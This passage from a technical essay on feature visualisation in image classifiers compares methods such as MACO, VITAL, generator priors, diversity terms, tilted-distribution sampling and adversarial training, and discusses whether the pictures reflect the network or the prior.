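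Fort and Whitaker also changed the optimisation target by adding other captions with positive or negative weights. They gave "Optical Character Recognition" a weight of −0.3 or −0.6 because otherwise the caption's content tends to appear in the picture as written words. CLIP does respond to written words, so removing them gives a better picture of a volcano but leaves out some of what CLIP scores highly as a volcano.

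### A fixed Fourier magnitude

MACO, the method of Fel and colleagues, takes more from photographs, namely the average strength of every wave. A Fourier transform gives each wave a magnitude $r$ and a phase $\varphi$, which determines where its crests lie. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over ImageNet and searches only over the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[ a\left( \tau\left( F^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}) \right) \right) \right]$$

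The choice is based on experiments in which people recognised objects mainly from phase. The transformations are random crops, which cover about 25% of the image on average, and a little noise.

MACO fixes the magnitude of each frequency at its average in photographs, so high-frequency waves can no longer grow beyond their usual strength. But no real photograph has exactly the average spectrum. A chain-link fence, for example, concentrates its power in a few frequencies, and MACO cannot reproduce that. It also can't leave most of the picture blank, because fixed magnitudes fix the total contrast, so the search must fill the background with something. Fel and colleagues fade out unimportant areas with a transparency mask computed from the gradients during the run. They also acknowledge that revealing a spurious feature may require a picture with an unnatural spectrum.

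One experiment compared MACO with a Fourier preconditioner on two transformers and a ResNet, using 500 pictures that each maximised one ImageNet logit. Six other classifiers then labelled the pictures. For the ResNet, these classifiers gave the intended label to between 82% and 97% of the MACO pictures, depending on the classifier, and to between 20% and 64% of the Fourier pictures. For the standard ViT, the ranges were 48% to 84% for MACO and 25% to 62% for the Fourier preconditioner.

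In a version of Zimmermann and colleagues' task, 174 participants chose between two partly covered copies of a photograph. MACO's pictures doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with no pictures, or multiplied them by 2.5 without the mask. The Fourier preconditioner gave no significant improvement. However, all the units were classes such as "broccoli" and "hot dog". A recognisable picture shows participants which object matters, and the class name might have helped as much.

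An ablation on FlexiViT, one of the transformers, is more informative about the search. The table shows the logit of the pictures and their FID, which measures how far their features, as a set, are from those of real photographs. Each of the first four rows removes one more part of MACO.

| Search | Logit | FID |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 5.12 | 211.0 |
| Without the mask | 5.05 | 208.1 |
| Also without crops | 8.18 | 299.2 |
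| Also without noise | 11.7 | 324.5 |
| Fourier preconditioner with transformations | 3.22 | 259.0 |
| Fourier preconditioner alone | 12.4 | 312.5 |

Fixing the magnitudes lowers the logit only slightly, from 12.4 to 11.7. The transformations lower it much more, and they account for most of the improvement in FID. This is evidence against a simple version of the claim about selection. On this network, the more natural pictures get less than half the logit of the less natural ones, so a search for the highest logit should not select them. A weaker version of the claim could still hold if the natural pictures score as highly as good photographs do, but the ablation doesn't include photographs.

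### Matching the features of real photographs

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) look for an image whose features are distributed like those of real photographs, rather than one that maximises the response. For a class, they compare the image with 50 random training photographs of that class. For a hidden unit, they compare it with the 50 image patches that activate the unit most, each from a different photograph.

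The comparison works channel by channel. The program sorts a channel's values over all positions in the generated image, does the same for each reference photograph, and averages the sorted lists of the references. It then minimises the mean squared difference:

$$L = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( z_{(i)} - \bar{z}'_{(i)} \right)^2$$

where $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest value in the generated image and $\bar{z}'_{(i)}$ the averaged reference value. Suppose a channel detects dogs' ears and its sorted values in the photographs are (0, 0, 1, 9). A generated image full of ears might have (0, 7, 8, 9), which gives a loss of 24.5. Ordinary activation maximisation would reward the extra ears.

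However, sorting discards position, so an image with its ears in the wrong place has the same loss for that channel, and only other channels or layers can correct the error. Görgün and colleagues attribute some unrealistic structures, for instance in a Persian cat, to this loss of local detail. The method also discourages features that are rare in the references, even if the unit responds to them strongly.

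In tests by Görgün and colleagues, ResNet-50 gave the intended label to 99.9% of VITAL's pictures. They also had CLIP label each picture to check whether a different model could recognise it. CLIP was right for 66.6% of them, compared with 69.1% of real photographs and 12.9% of MACO's pictures. When the pictures were made from the transformer ViT-L-32 instead, CLIP recognised 56.0% of VITAL's and 17.5% of MACO's.

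ResNet-50 correctly classified only 29.4% of MACO's pictures, far below the 82% to 97% that Fel and colleagues measured with other classifiers. The ResNets and image sizes differed, and MACO optimises crops instead of the whole picture, so these scores evidently depend a lot on the settings. Judging the pictures by eye is no more reliable. Görgün and colleagues found MACO's pictures easier to read at a higher resolution, but at that resolution ResNet-50 recognised only 2.1% of them and CLIP 1.6%.

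They also ran a study with 58 people. In the hardest part, participants described a picture without knowing the class, and a text model measured how close each description was to the correct label. This task comes close to the stricter test of recognisability that fooling images call for. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods. In a smaller study, 42 people did the task with the covered photographs. For hidden units, they were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with a Fourier preconditioner, but the study covered only nine such units.

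VITAL's pictures of hidden units also produce strong responses. Across 90 units in ResNet-50, they activated the unit more strongly than one of its top 50 photographs about 56% of the time, compared with 26% for MACO. This is some of the best evidence that fairly natural pictures can activate a unit as strongly as the best photographs do.

For VITAL's class pictures, the loss compares layers below the output, so it doesn't use the weights of the class output. The class affects the picture only through the choice of photographs. A VITAL picture of a bell pepper therefore shows what pepper photographs look like in terms of the network's features, but gives little evidence of which of those features the "bell pepper" output uses.

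Görgün and colleagues can weight each feature by its relevance to the unit, which they estimate by tracing the response back through the layers. They do this by default for hidden units. When they tried it on the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the picture kept only the cap and the colour of the spore print. They describe a trade-off between what people find easy to understand and what the network uses, and they chose the more understandable version for their main class pictures.

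They also tested how much depends on the references by adding photographs of other classes to them:

| Photographs from other classes | ResNet-50 accuracy | CLIP accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.90% | 66.62% | 58.79 |
| 5 | 99.97% | 61.03% | 72.73 |
| 10 | 99.83% | 56.20% | 86.73 |
| 20 | 99.93% | 47.30% | 113.30 |

Every row used the same ResNet-50 weights. ResNet-50's accuracy on the pictures hardly changed from row to row, but CLIP recognised fewer and fewer of them. A good part of the recognisability therefore comes from the reference photographs, and ResNet-50's own score did not show that the pictures were getting worse.

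### Generator networks

The strongest assumption is that every allowed picture must come from a network that has learned to draw photographs. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator $G$ that turns a code $y$ of 4,096 numbers into an image. They searched over the code:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \left[ a(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert \right]$$

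The gradient runs back through the classifier to the image, and then through the generator to the code. A small penalty ($\lambda = 0.005$) and a limit on each number in the code keep it in the range that real photographs produce. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

The generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activity in one of CaffeNet's late layers. It was trained to produce images that were close to the original in pixels and in CaffeNet's features, and that a third network would classify as real. Changing one number in its input code alters the whole picture in a coordinated way, so the search cannot add noise pixel by pixel. The resulting pictures of CaffeNet's classes look almost like photographs.

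Features the generator can't produce won't appear in the picture, even if the unit responds to them. The generator produces poor faces, so units that detect human or animal faces get poor pictures. Quality also drops when the classifier is GoogLeNet or ResNet instead of CaffeNet. Possible reasons are the mismatch between generator and classifier and the greater depth of those networks. The method still worked well on a network trained to classify scenes, which had nearly the same design as CaffeNet.

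In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues suggested that classifiers learn parts and textures more than overall structure. They reversed that view after seeing whole, well-formed objects in the new pictures, and concluded that even the last layer captures a great deal of global structure. But a generator trained on photographs would tend to draw whole objects for almost any classifier.

### Did the network or the prior supply the picture?

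Fort and Whitaker argue that recognisable pictures from an unchanged classifier show that it already contained the necessary information, and that "seeds of generation are hidden in all discriminative models". The argument is strongest for weak priors. An L2 penalty contains no information about dogs, so dog faces in a penalised picture must come from the network. The volcano must come from the network too. Accuracy on photographs would not guarantee this, since the network's gradient has to lead from noise to a volcano through images unlike anything in its training data.

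The argument applies less straightforwardly to learned priors. Fel and colleagues say that a generator's contribution cannot be separated from that of the network under study. In *"I know it when I see it"*, Offert (2017) objects more broadly that using any regulariser already means interpreting the unit in terms of natural images. The unit may respond to something that has no equivalent in such images.

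In one of Offert's examples, Gabriel Goh used the generator method on a Yahoo network that detects pornography, and searched for the least pornographic images possible. He got hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. Goh thought the network had probably seen such scenes in training as examples of harmless pictures. That may be right, but landscapes could also be what a generator trained on ImageNet produces when nothing else is required. Testing whether the network gives landscape photographs lower scores than other harmless photographs would help to decide between these explanations.

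How researchers choose their methods is a separate problem. *Feature Visualization*, an essay on the website of the research group Explainable Intelligent Systems (not the article of the same title by Olah and colleagues), points out that researchers keep a change to the method only if it makes the pictures easier to understand. It compares this to trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Pictures selected for being intelligible can't be evidence that the units are intelligible. The essay says such pictures are still useful for exploration, since they bring out the most intelligible part of what a unit does.

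In their generator experiments, Nguyen and colleagues tried random settings and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a unit and how recognisable it was. A NeurIPS 2016 reviewer of their paper asked why more recognisable pictures should then improve anyone's understanding of the network. The reviewer's example was a neuron in a grasshopper's hearing system that responds most to sounds the animal would never hear in nature. A faithful picture of what such a unit detects would look wrong to us, so choosing settings by how good the images look would tend to reject it.

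I would not conclude that recognisable pictures are worthless, and researchers can check them against other evidence. *SALVE*, for instance, 

uses a synthetic picture with the texture of a golf ball to support the claim that a feature detects golf balls. But *SALVE* also marks where the feature responds in real photographs, and tests what happens to the network's predictions when the feature's influence changes.

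### An experiment that could separate them

A researcher can find out what comes from the network by changing the network in a known way and keeping the prior fixed. In a test described in their survey, Nguyen and colleagues trained CaffeNet on ImageNet photographs with the colour channels swapped, so that red, green and blue became blue, red and green. They then visualised its classes with the generator method. The pictures had the swapped colours, so the colours must have come from the network.

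Colour is the easy case because the generator only has to recolour objects it can already draw. The dispute is mostly about structure. According to the survey, the generator can also produce blurry and cut-up images, so it doesn't force every picture to show a whole object. It could still favour whole objects when the classifier's score would be the same either way.

A stricter control would use a classifier that cannot detect how parts are arranged, for example one that scores small patches separately and adds up the scores. If the generator still drew whole bell peppers, the arrangement of their parts would have to come from the prior. If it drew scattered pieces of pepper for this classifier and whole peppers only for an ordinary one, the arrangement would come from the ordinary classifier. The researcher would need to fix all settings in advance, because choosing the ones that give the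 best-looking peppers could hide the difference. People would also need to judge the pictures without knowing which classifier was used for each.

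## Why repeated runs show too little of what a unit detects

A recognisable picture whose content comes entirely from the network can still mislead, because it may show only part of what the unit responds to. In *Feature Visualization*, an ordinary search for one GoogLeNet unit produced a picture with eyes and only downward-curving edges, like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers searched for several pictures at once, favouring differences between them, some had no eyes and one had edges that curve upwards. The unit mostly detects fur texture. Photographs broadly confirm this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur. Another GoogLeNet unit responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies, and a picture of a cat would not show that the unit also responds to cars.

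These distinct kinds of image are the unit's facets. Mode collapse here means that repeated searches tend to produce images of only one facet out of many. The term comes from generative adversarial networks, image generators trained against a discriminator, where it means that the trained generator produces only some of the kinds of image in its training data. That is a failure of training, whereas activation maximisation trains nothing and each run is a separate search.

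Runs can also agree because the unit detects only one thing. A first-layer unit has a single best pattern, its filter, and every run should find it. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) saw no noticeably different facets in the first two layers of CaffeNet, but increasingly different ones from the third layer on. Agreement between runs therefore can't show whether a unit has one facet or the search has missed others, so a researcher has to check against photographs.

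### Different starts, similar pictures

Mode collapse has two causes. The search may keep reaching similar maxima even though others exist. Each maximum is also a single image, which cannot represent the range of inputs a unit detects, even if the search works perfectly.

At a coarse scale, all noise images are nearly the same flat grey. If pixel values vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average brightness of a 56 × 56 block has a standard deviation of only $\sigma/56$. This similarity may be why so many runs develop the same content.

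In "Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled", Nguyen and colleagues started their regularised runs of gradient ascent from the average photograph plus noise with a standard deviation of only 1/255, about one brightness level. Even from such similar starts, the runs reached different local maxima and gave different images for the same class. But nothing in the procedure makes the runs cover the different facets of the class, and two different images can show the same one. Moving a dog's face twenty pixels to the left, for example, changes many pixel values but reveals nothing more about what the unit detects.

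The generator method shows this lack of variety more clearly. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, reproduced the method for the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant. The pictures varied slightly in viewing angle and had two or three flowers, but nearly all were close-ups of one plant against a green background. Randomly chosen training photographs of cardoons vary much more.

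The nine training photographs that activate the cardoon output most strongly look much like the generated pictures, so the search is not the only reason the runs show so little. If the unit responds most strongly to close-ups, a better search for the strongest response would return more close-ups.

### A maximum is a single image

Even if the search always finds the highest point and the image prior is exactly right, the result may be unlike nearly all the images it is supposed to represent.

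If natural images were white noise, with each of the 150,528 values drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, the most probable image would have every value at zero. As with the bell-shaped distribution in 3,072 dimensions, nearly all samples would lie far from it, here at a distance of about $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$. The thin shell that contains these samples is called the typical set, and it excludes the most probable image. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that the probability of a sample lying within half that distance of zero is below $10^{-9193}$.

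The most probable image can be a poor guide to what a unit detects, but this depends on the unit, because an untypical image can still be informative. For example, if the pixel values of 224 × 224 colour images are independent standard normal variables, and a unit has response $w \cdot x$, where $w$ has length 1, then multiplying the density of each image by $e^{10\, w \cdot x}$ favours images that activate the unit. The most probable image becomes $10w$, a clean picture of the filter. A sample is $10w$ plus noise of length about 388, so a person would see only the noise.

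A unit with several facets is a harder case. Suppose that 99% of the images that activate a unit belong to facet A and 1% to facet B. Each facet is a Gaussian cloud, the clouds are far apart, and B's standard deviation is 10% smaller in every dimension. The density at the centre of a cloud is proportional to $1/\sigma^n$, so B's peak is higher by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{99} \left( \frac{1}{0.9} \right)^{150{,}528} \approx 10^{6886}$$

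A perfect search would return facet B every time, although it accounts for only one image in a hundred. The example shows that the height of a peak may be almost unrelated to how common a facet is, although real photographs don't follow Gaussian distributions.

### Starting from averaged photographs

One remedy is to direct each run to a different facet, which Wei and colleagues tried in 2015. According to *Feature Visualization*, they recorded the network's activations over the training set, clustered them, and searched for an image to match the centre of each cluster. Nguyen and colleagues describe the method as masking some of the network's pathways during back-propagation, and say it showed only two facets per class output.

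Their own method changes the starting image. For the "bell pepper" output, they took the roughly 1,300 training photographs of bell peppers and recorded the 4,096 numbers that each produces in CaffeNet's last layer before the class outputs. They reduced these to 50 numbers and then to two, which placed the photographs on a flat map with similar ones close together. A clustering algorithm divided the map into ten groups. For each group, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest its centre, pixel by pixel, and ran a regularised search from this blurry average. For a hidden unit, they instead clustered the 1,000 validation images or patches that activate it most.

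The bell pepper runs produced pictures of a single red pepper on a white background, green peppers on the plant and a group of yellow peppers, among others. For "grocery store", the pictures included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park. Every run used the same network and objective, so the search could reach each of these facets from the right starting image. This is good evidence that repeated runs show too little partly because they end at similar maxima.

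The photographs do supply some of the variety, though. An average of 15 images contains a colour scheme and a rough layout, and perhaps faint copies of the originals for the search to restore. To examine this, Nguyen and colleagues started from blends of two photographs from different groups. The search usually moved to one of the two facets rather than a mixture, but it changed details such as the number of ostriches, so it does more than sharpen the starting image.

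A run that starts in one facet can end in another. Runs that began with stuffed or cut-open peppers seemed to produce whole ones. The network may never have learned to associate stuffing with the class, or whole peppers may be so common in training that most runs end with them. For some hidden units, starting points as different as a white photocopier and a truck led to the same result, such as a yellow dog. The researcher also has to choose the number of groups in advance, so choosing ten gives ten pictures regardless of how many facets the unit has.

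### Pushing pictures apart

The varied dog-fur pictures came from a method that needs no photographs. It searches for several pictures at once and adds a diversity term to the objective. Let $z_i(p)$ be the response of channel $i$ at position $p$ in some layer. The Gram matrix of a picture is

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p z_i(p)\, z_j(p)$$

It records which channels are active in the same places, but not where those places are. The diversity term compares the Gram matrices of every pair of pictures $m$ and $n$, with each matrix written out as one long list:

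$$C = -\sum_{m} \sum_{n \neq m} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_m) \cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_n)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_m) \rVert \, \lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_n) \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, and the search raises $C$ together with the unit's response to the pictures.

Suppose a layer has two channels and a picture activates only the first, with a value of 2 at one position. Its list is (4, 0, 0, 0). A second picture with the same pattern in a different place has the same list, so the similarity is 1 and merely moving an object doesn't count as variety. A picture that activates only the second channel has the list (0, 0, 0, 4), and its similarity to the first picture is 0.

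The term rewards any difference between the pictures, including differences that have nothing to do with the unit. *Feature Visualization* reports unrelated artefacts, such as eyes, and unnatural divisions. For a unit that responds to balls, the pictures didn't clearly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. An extra object in one picture is therefore weak evidence that the unit detects it. The dog-fur pictures without eyes are stronger evidence, because they still activate the unit.

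It is also unclear how different the pictures should be and which measure of similarity to use, questions Nguyen and colleagues raise in their survey. They also describe getting variety by activating a second unit at the same time. Combining the "candle" unit with "castle" gave a castle on fire, and combining it with "piano" gave a candle on a piano. Because the researcher chooses the second unit, these pictures give little evidence of which facets are common.

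### Sampling with noise

If a single maximum can't represent a range, one can draw samples from a distribution instead. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* adds two terms to gradient ascent:

$$x \leftarrow x + \varepsilon_1 \frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} + \varepsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(c \mid x)}{\partial x} + N(0, \varepsilon_3^2)$$

The $\varepsilon_1$ term moves the image towards more probable images, whatever their class. The $\varepsilon_2$ term raises the network's confidence in class $c$, and the $\varepsilon_3$ term adds random noise. Naive gradient ascent on the logarithm of the confidence has $(\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2, \varepsilon_3) = (0, 1, 0)$. With suitable values for all three, the rule approximates Langevin sampling, a standard method, and over a long run each kind of image should appear about as often as it does among real images of the class.

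The gradient of $\log p(x)$ comes from a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise from its input. If it learned on noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and turns $x$ into the cleaned version $R(x)$, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} \approx \frac{R(x) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

On raw pixels, the autoencoder modelled photographs poorly and the run moved slowly from one kind of image to another, so Nguyen and colleagues applied the rule to the input code of an image generator instead.

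The version with the best images used $\varepsilon_1 = 10^{-5}$, $\varepsilon_2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon_3 = 10^{-17}$, where $\varepsilon_3$ sets the noise, so noise can hardly explain the variety of its images. Langevin sampling with steps of size 1 needs noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. A computer that stores 16 digits would round $10^{-17}$ away when adding it to a number near 1. More noise often made the images worse and did not necessarily make the run explore faster. Nguyen and colleagues say that the only difference from the earlier generator method, which kept returning the same image, is the learned prior on the codes, so the prior probably produces the variety. But with so little noise the method isn't really sampling, and the share of its pictures that show a facet doesn't show how common that facet is.

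The variety is still useful. For a hidden AlexNet unit known as a face detector, the pictures showed several types of human face, dog faces, and things that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house. But mode collapse in the original sense can limit this method too, because the search will miss any facet that the generator never learned to produce.

### The closest distribution to natural images

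Zhou and colleagues start from the question of what a set of pictures should represent. They look for a distribution $q$ whose images activate the unit strongly on average but otherwise stay as close as possible to the natural-image distribution $p$. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[ \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \right]$$

which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Writing $s(x)$ for the unit's response, the answer is the tilted distribution

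$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and $\beta \geq 0$ sets the strength of the tilt.

The proof is short. For any distribution $q$, the logarithm of $q/p$ is the logarithm of $q/q_\beta$ plus the logarithm of $q_\beta/p$, and the latter is $\beta s(x) - \log Z$. Averaging over $q$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\beta) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_q[s(x)] - \log Z$$

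Each of the last two terms has the same value for all distributions with the same mean response. Only $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\beta)$ can differ, and it is smallest, at zero, when $q = q_\beta$.

Suppose that 90% of photographs give a response of 0, 9% a response of 1 and 1% a response of 2. With $\beta = 2$, the tilt multiplies the weights of these three groups by 1, 7.4 and 54.6. After rescaling, their shares are 43%, 31% and 26%, and the mean response has risen from 0.11 to 0.83. With $\beta = 10$, the group with the strongest response makes up 99.96%. Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the distribution of natural images unchanged, and letting $\beta$ grow without bound gives activation maximisation, which selects the single image with the strongest response. A researcher can choose any value in between.

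Researchers often keep only the images that activate a unit above some threshold. The same proof shows that, at an equal mean response, the thresholded set is never closer to natural images than the tilted distribution. However, the tilt controls only the mean response. In the example with $\beta = 2$, 43% of the images don't activate the unit at all, so a researcher would learn nothing from them about what it detects.

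Zhou and colleagues sample pictures from the tilted distribution using a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step of their sampler, EnergyDPS, the model estimates the finished image from the current noisy one. The sampler then takes an ordinary denoising step, which adds some fresh noise, and shifts the result in the direction that raises the unit's response to the estimated image.

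This only approximates the tilt. Exact sampling would require knowing the tilted distribution at every noise level, and EnergyDPS instead uses the gradient at the estimated image. In the experiments, the sampler also stops pushing the response up once it passes a cap. The proof of closeness therefore holds only for an exact sampler, and the pictures have to be assessed separately.

### Results on DINOv3

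Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on a convolutional version of DINOv3. They visualised features from a second network rather than DINOv3's own neurons. This second network rewrites one layer's activity using a large dictionary, with only 64 entries active at each position. They compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which optimises the text prompt of an image generator. They tuned the three methods so that 100 random features responded about equally strongly to each method's images, with average responses between 15.3 and 16.5. On an automatic measure of image quality, EnergyDPS scored 0.58, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer 0.33.

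Without knowing which method had made the pictures, four people then rated from 1 to 4 how clearly the four pictures for each feature showed a common concept. All four people gave EnergyDPS the highest average, but they disagreed about how much better it was. One person's averages were 2.90 for EnergyDPS and 2.77 for MACO, while another's were 3.57 and 1.02.

These ratings are evidence that the pictures are clear, but not that they are varied. The raters looked for what four pictures have in common, so a method that showed the same facet four times could score very well. The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of unit. When GPT-5.4 rated EnergyDPS pictures of 100 ordinary neurons and 100 dictionary features, the neurons averaged 2.24 and the features 2.90. Zhou and colleagues take this as support for studying features. That seems reasonable, but pictures of a neuron that responds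 to cats, foxes and cars ought to differ, and they would get a lower rating on this scale because of it.

A series of pictures for one feature is more relevant to mode collapse. At low responses, the pictures mostly showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, often without a ball. As the response rose, a tennis ball appeared and the surroundings became more variable. A search for the strongest response would produce pictures of the ball but not the court. This is only one example, but it suggests that looking at moderate responses can reveal more than repeating the search for the strongest response.

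The main comparison used strong responses, where a tilted distribution is furthest from natural images. For another feature, the diffusion model's ordinary samples had a mean response of 0.001, and the guided samples reached a mean of 16.17. A measure of the distance between sets of images was 0.32 for two sets of ordinary samples, 29.7 for guided samples with a mean response of 6.17, and 64.7 for those with a mean of 16.17. Weaker guidance would probably have shown more of each feature's range.

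The pictures also depend on what the diffusion model has learned. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the ImageNet model with one trained only on faces, the quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48. A facet that is rare in the model's training images will also be rare in its samples, unless the unit responds to that facet strongly enough to offset its rarity.

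## Why adversarially trained networks give recognisable images

Regularisers, generators and sampling change the search and leave the network as it is. Adversarial training changes the network instead, and naive gradient ascent on raw pixels then often gives recognisable pictures. The search alone therefore cannot explain the static that ordinarily trained networks give.

### Training on worst-case images

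Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ with the lowest average loss $L_\theta(x, y)$ over labelled photographs. Adversarial training minimises the worst loss within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of each photograph:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta, y) \right]$$

Each training step therefore includes a small search. The computer takes a photograph of a bell pepper and follows the gradient for a few steps to make the network as wrong about it as possible, without changing the photograph by more than $\varepsilon$. It then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered photograph as a bell pepper. Once the weights have changed, a different alteration misleads the network most, so the computer has to search again at the next step.

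In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used seven steps for each of these searches and an $\varepsilon$ of 3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over 150,528 values, moves each one by $3/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.008$, or about two brightness levels out of 256, which people would hardly notice.

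### The same search on two kinds of network

Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-50 both normally and adversarially, on ImageNet and on a simpler version with nine broad classes such as "dog" and "bird". To visualise a unit in the last layer before the class outputs, they started from noise or a random photograph and took 200 gradient steps to raise the unit's response. They required the image to stay within a distance of 1,000 of its starting point, but two valid images are never more than 388 apart, so the limit had no effect and the method was naive gradient ascent.

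On the ordinary network, the results looked meaningless, and many still resembled the starting image. On the robust network, maximising a unit's activation produced the same recognisable concept from different starting points, including noise. The concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. Maximising one unit added stripes to any starting photograph, and maximising another added red limbs.

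For comparison, Engstrom and colleagues looked at pictures made from ordinary networks by modified searches. They made some themselves from VGG16, using random shifts and rotations. Others, made from GoogLeNet, came from Olah and colleagues, who had also used a preconditioner. Both sets looked better than pictures from unmodified searches, but it was still hard to say what most of them showed.

| | Naive gradient ascent | Modified search |
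|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Meaningless patterns, or much like the starting image | More attractive pictures, few clear concepts in this layer |
| Robust network | Recognisable, with the same concept from different starts | Not part of the experiment |

The pictures in the left-hand column can be compared directly because the architecture and the search are the same. The top row is a weaker comparison because its naive and modified pictures come partly from different architectures, the researchers judged them all by eye, and the row covers only one layer. For class outputs and captions, however, modified searches such as Direct Ascent Synthesis get recognisable pictures from ordinary networks. So changing either the search or the training can be enough to remove the static.

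Engstrom and colleagues also tried to reconstruct images from the network's activity. Let $R(x)$ be the activity in the last layer before the class outputs. Starting from a photograph $x_1$, they looked for a change that makes its activity match that of another photograph, $x_2$:

$$\min_\delta \lVert R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2) \rVert_2$$

With the ordinary network, the result usually still looked like $x_1$, even though it produced nearly the same activity in the network as $x_2$. The robust network gave results that looked like $x_2$, even when the starting image was noise or $x_2$ showed an object outside the training classes.

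They then limited how far the search could move from $x_1$. On the ordinary network, a short distance was enough for a close match. On the robust network, the search failed until the limit was far larger than the changes used in training. This suggests that the robust network has far fewer images that look like one thing and produce the activity of another, not only that the search selects them less often, although a failed search cannot rule them out.

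### Robust networks can still be fooled

Not every robust network gives recognisable images. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) ran gradient ascent from noise on 18 CIFAR-10 networks and stopped each run when the confidence passed 90%. One of the most robust networks, which classifies 71% of photographs correctly under attack, gave recognisable horses, dogs and deer, but nothing recognisable for the other seven classes. A network that classifies 60% correctly under attack gave recognisable dogs and horses, and one that classifies 43% correctly gave nothing recognisable. On ImageNet, highly robust networks gave textures and parts of objects.

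Several things could explain why these pictures are worse than those of Engstrom and colleagues. The networks had trained on adversarial examples that limited the change to any single pixel value, rather than the L2 distance from the original image. The images were also tiny, and the runs stopped early.

Salvatore and colleagues also measured the number of independent directions in which the resulting images vary. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network, about 250 for the most robust ones, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. They conclude that ordinary networks confidently accept exponentially many images that people would not. The conclusion seems right, but the figure of 3,060 probably reflects the search as much as the network. The search starts from uniform noise, which already varies in all 3,072 directions. On ordinary networks it moved only a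 short way before it stopped, so its results would vary in nearly as many directions. On the most robust networks, it had to move about as far as the distance between two random noise images.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested robust networks on images with more recognisable content. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures. For each picture, two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently chose different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers tested agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, about what guessing would give.

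The 50% average is less damning than it sounds, because the two classifiers give opposite answers for every picture, so exactly one of them agrees with a person each time. A fairer measure is how often 17 other robust classifiers, which weren't used to make the pictures, agreed with people. They did so 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues note that in earlier work on small images, searching pixels for pictures on which two robust networks disagree often produced unrecognisable results. Robust networks therefore have fooling images too, but naive gradient ascent finds them less often.

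### Patterns that predict the class but are easy to reverse

Robust training may stop a network from relying on some patterns that predict the class correctly, as well as removing mistakes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain such patterns, which people don't notice and which a tiny change to the image can reverse.

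Their definition is for two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ of the image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it is correlated with the class:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robust if the correlation stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\,\right] > 0$$

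A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

Suppose each image has two measurable properties. The coarse one equals $y$ in 90% of images and $-y$ in the rest, and the fine one always equals $0.01y$. An attacker can shift each by 0.1. The coarse property has a usefulness of 0.8, which falls to 0.7 under attack. The fine one, once scaled to variance 1, has a usefulness of 1, but the attacker can move it from $0.01y$ to $-0.09y$, which lowers its usefulness to −9. A classifier that relies on the fine property gets every ordinary image right and every attacked image wrong, while one that relies on the coarse property gets 90% right in both cases. Ordinary training therefore favours the fine property, and adversarial training favours the coarse one, which lowers accuracy on ordinary images from 100% to 90%.

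To show that real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took a photograph of, say, a dog, changed it very slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network from scratch on only these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

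| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
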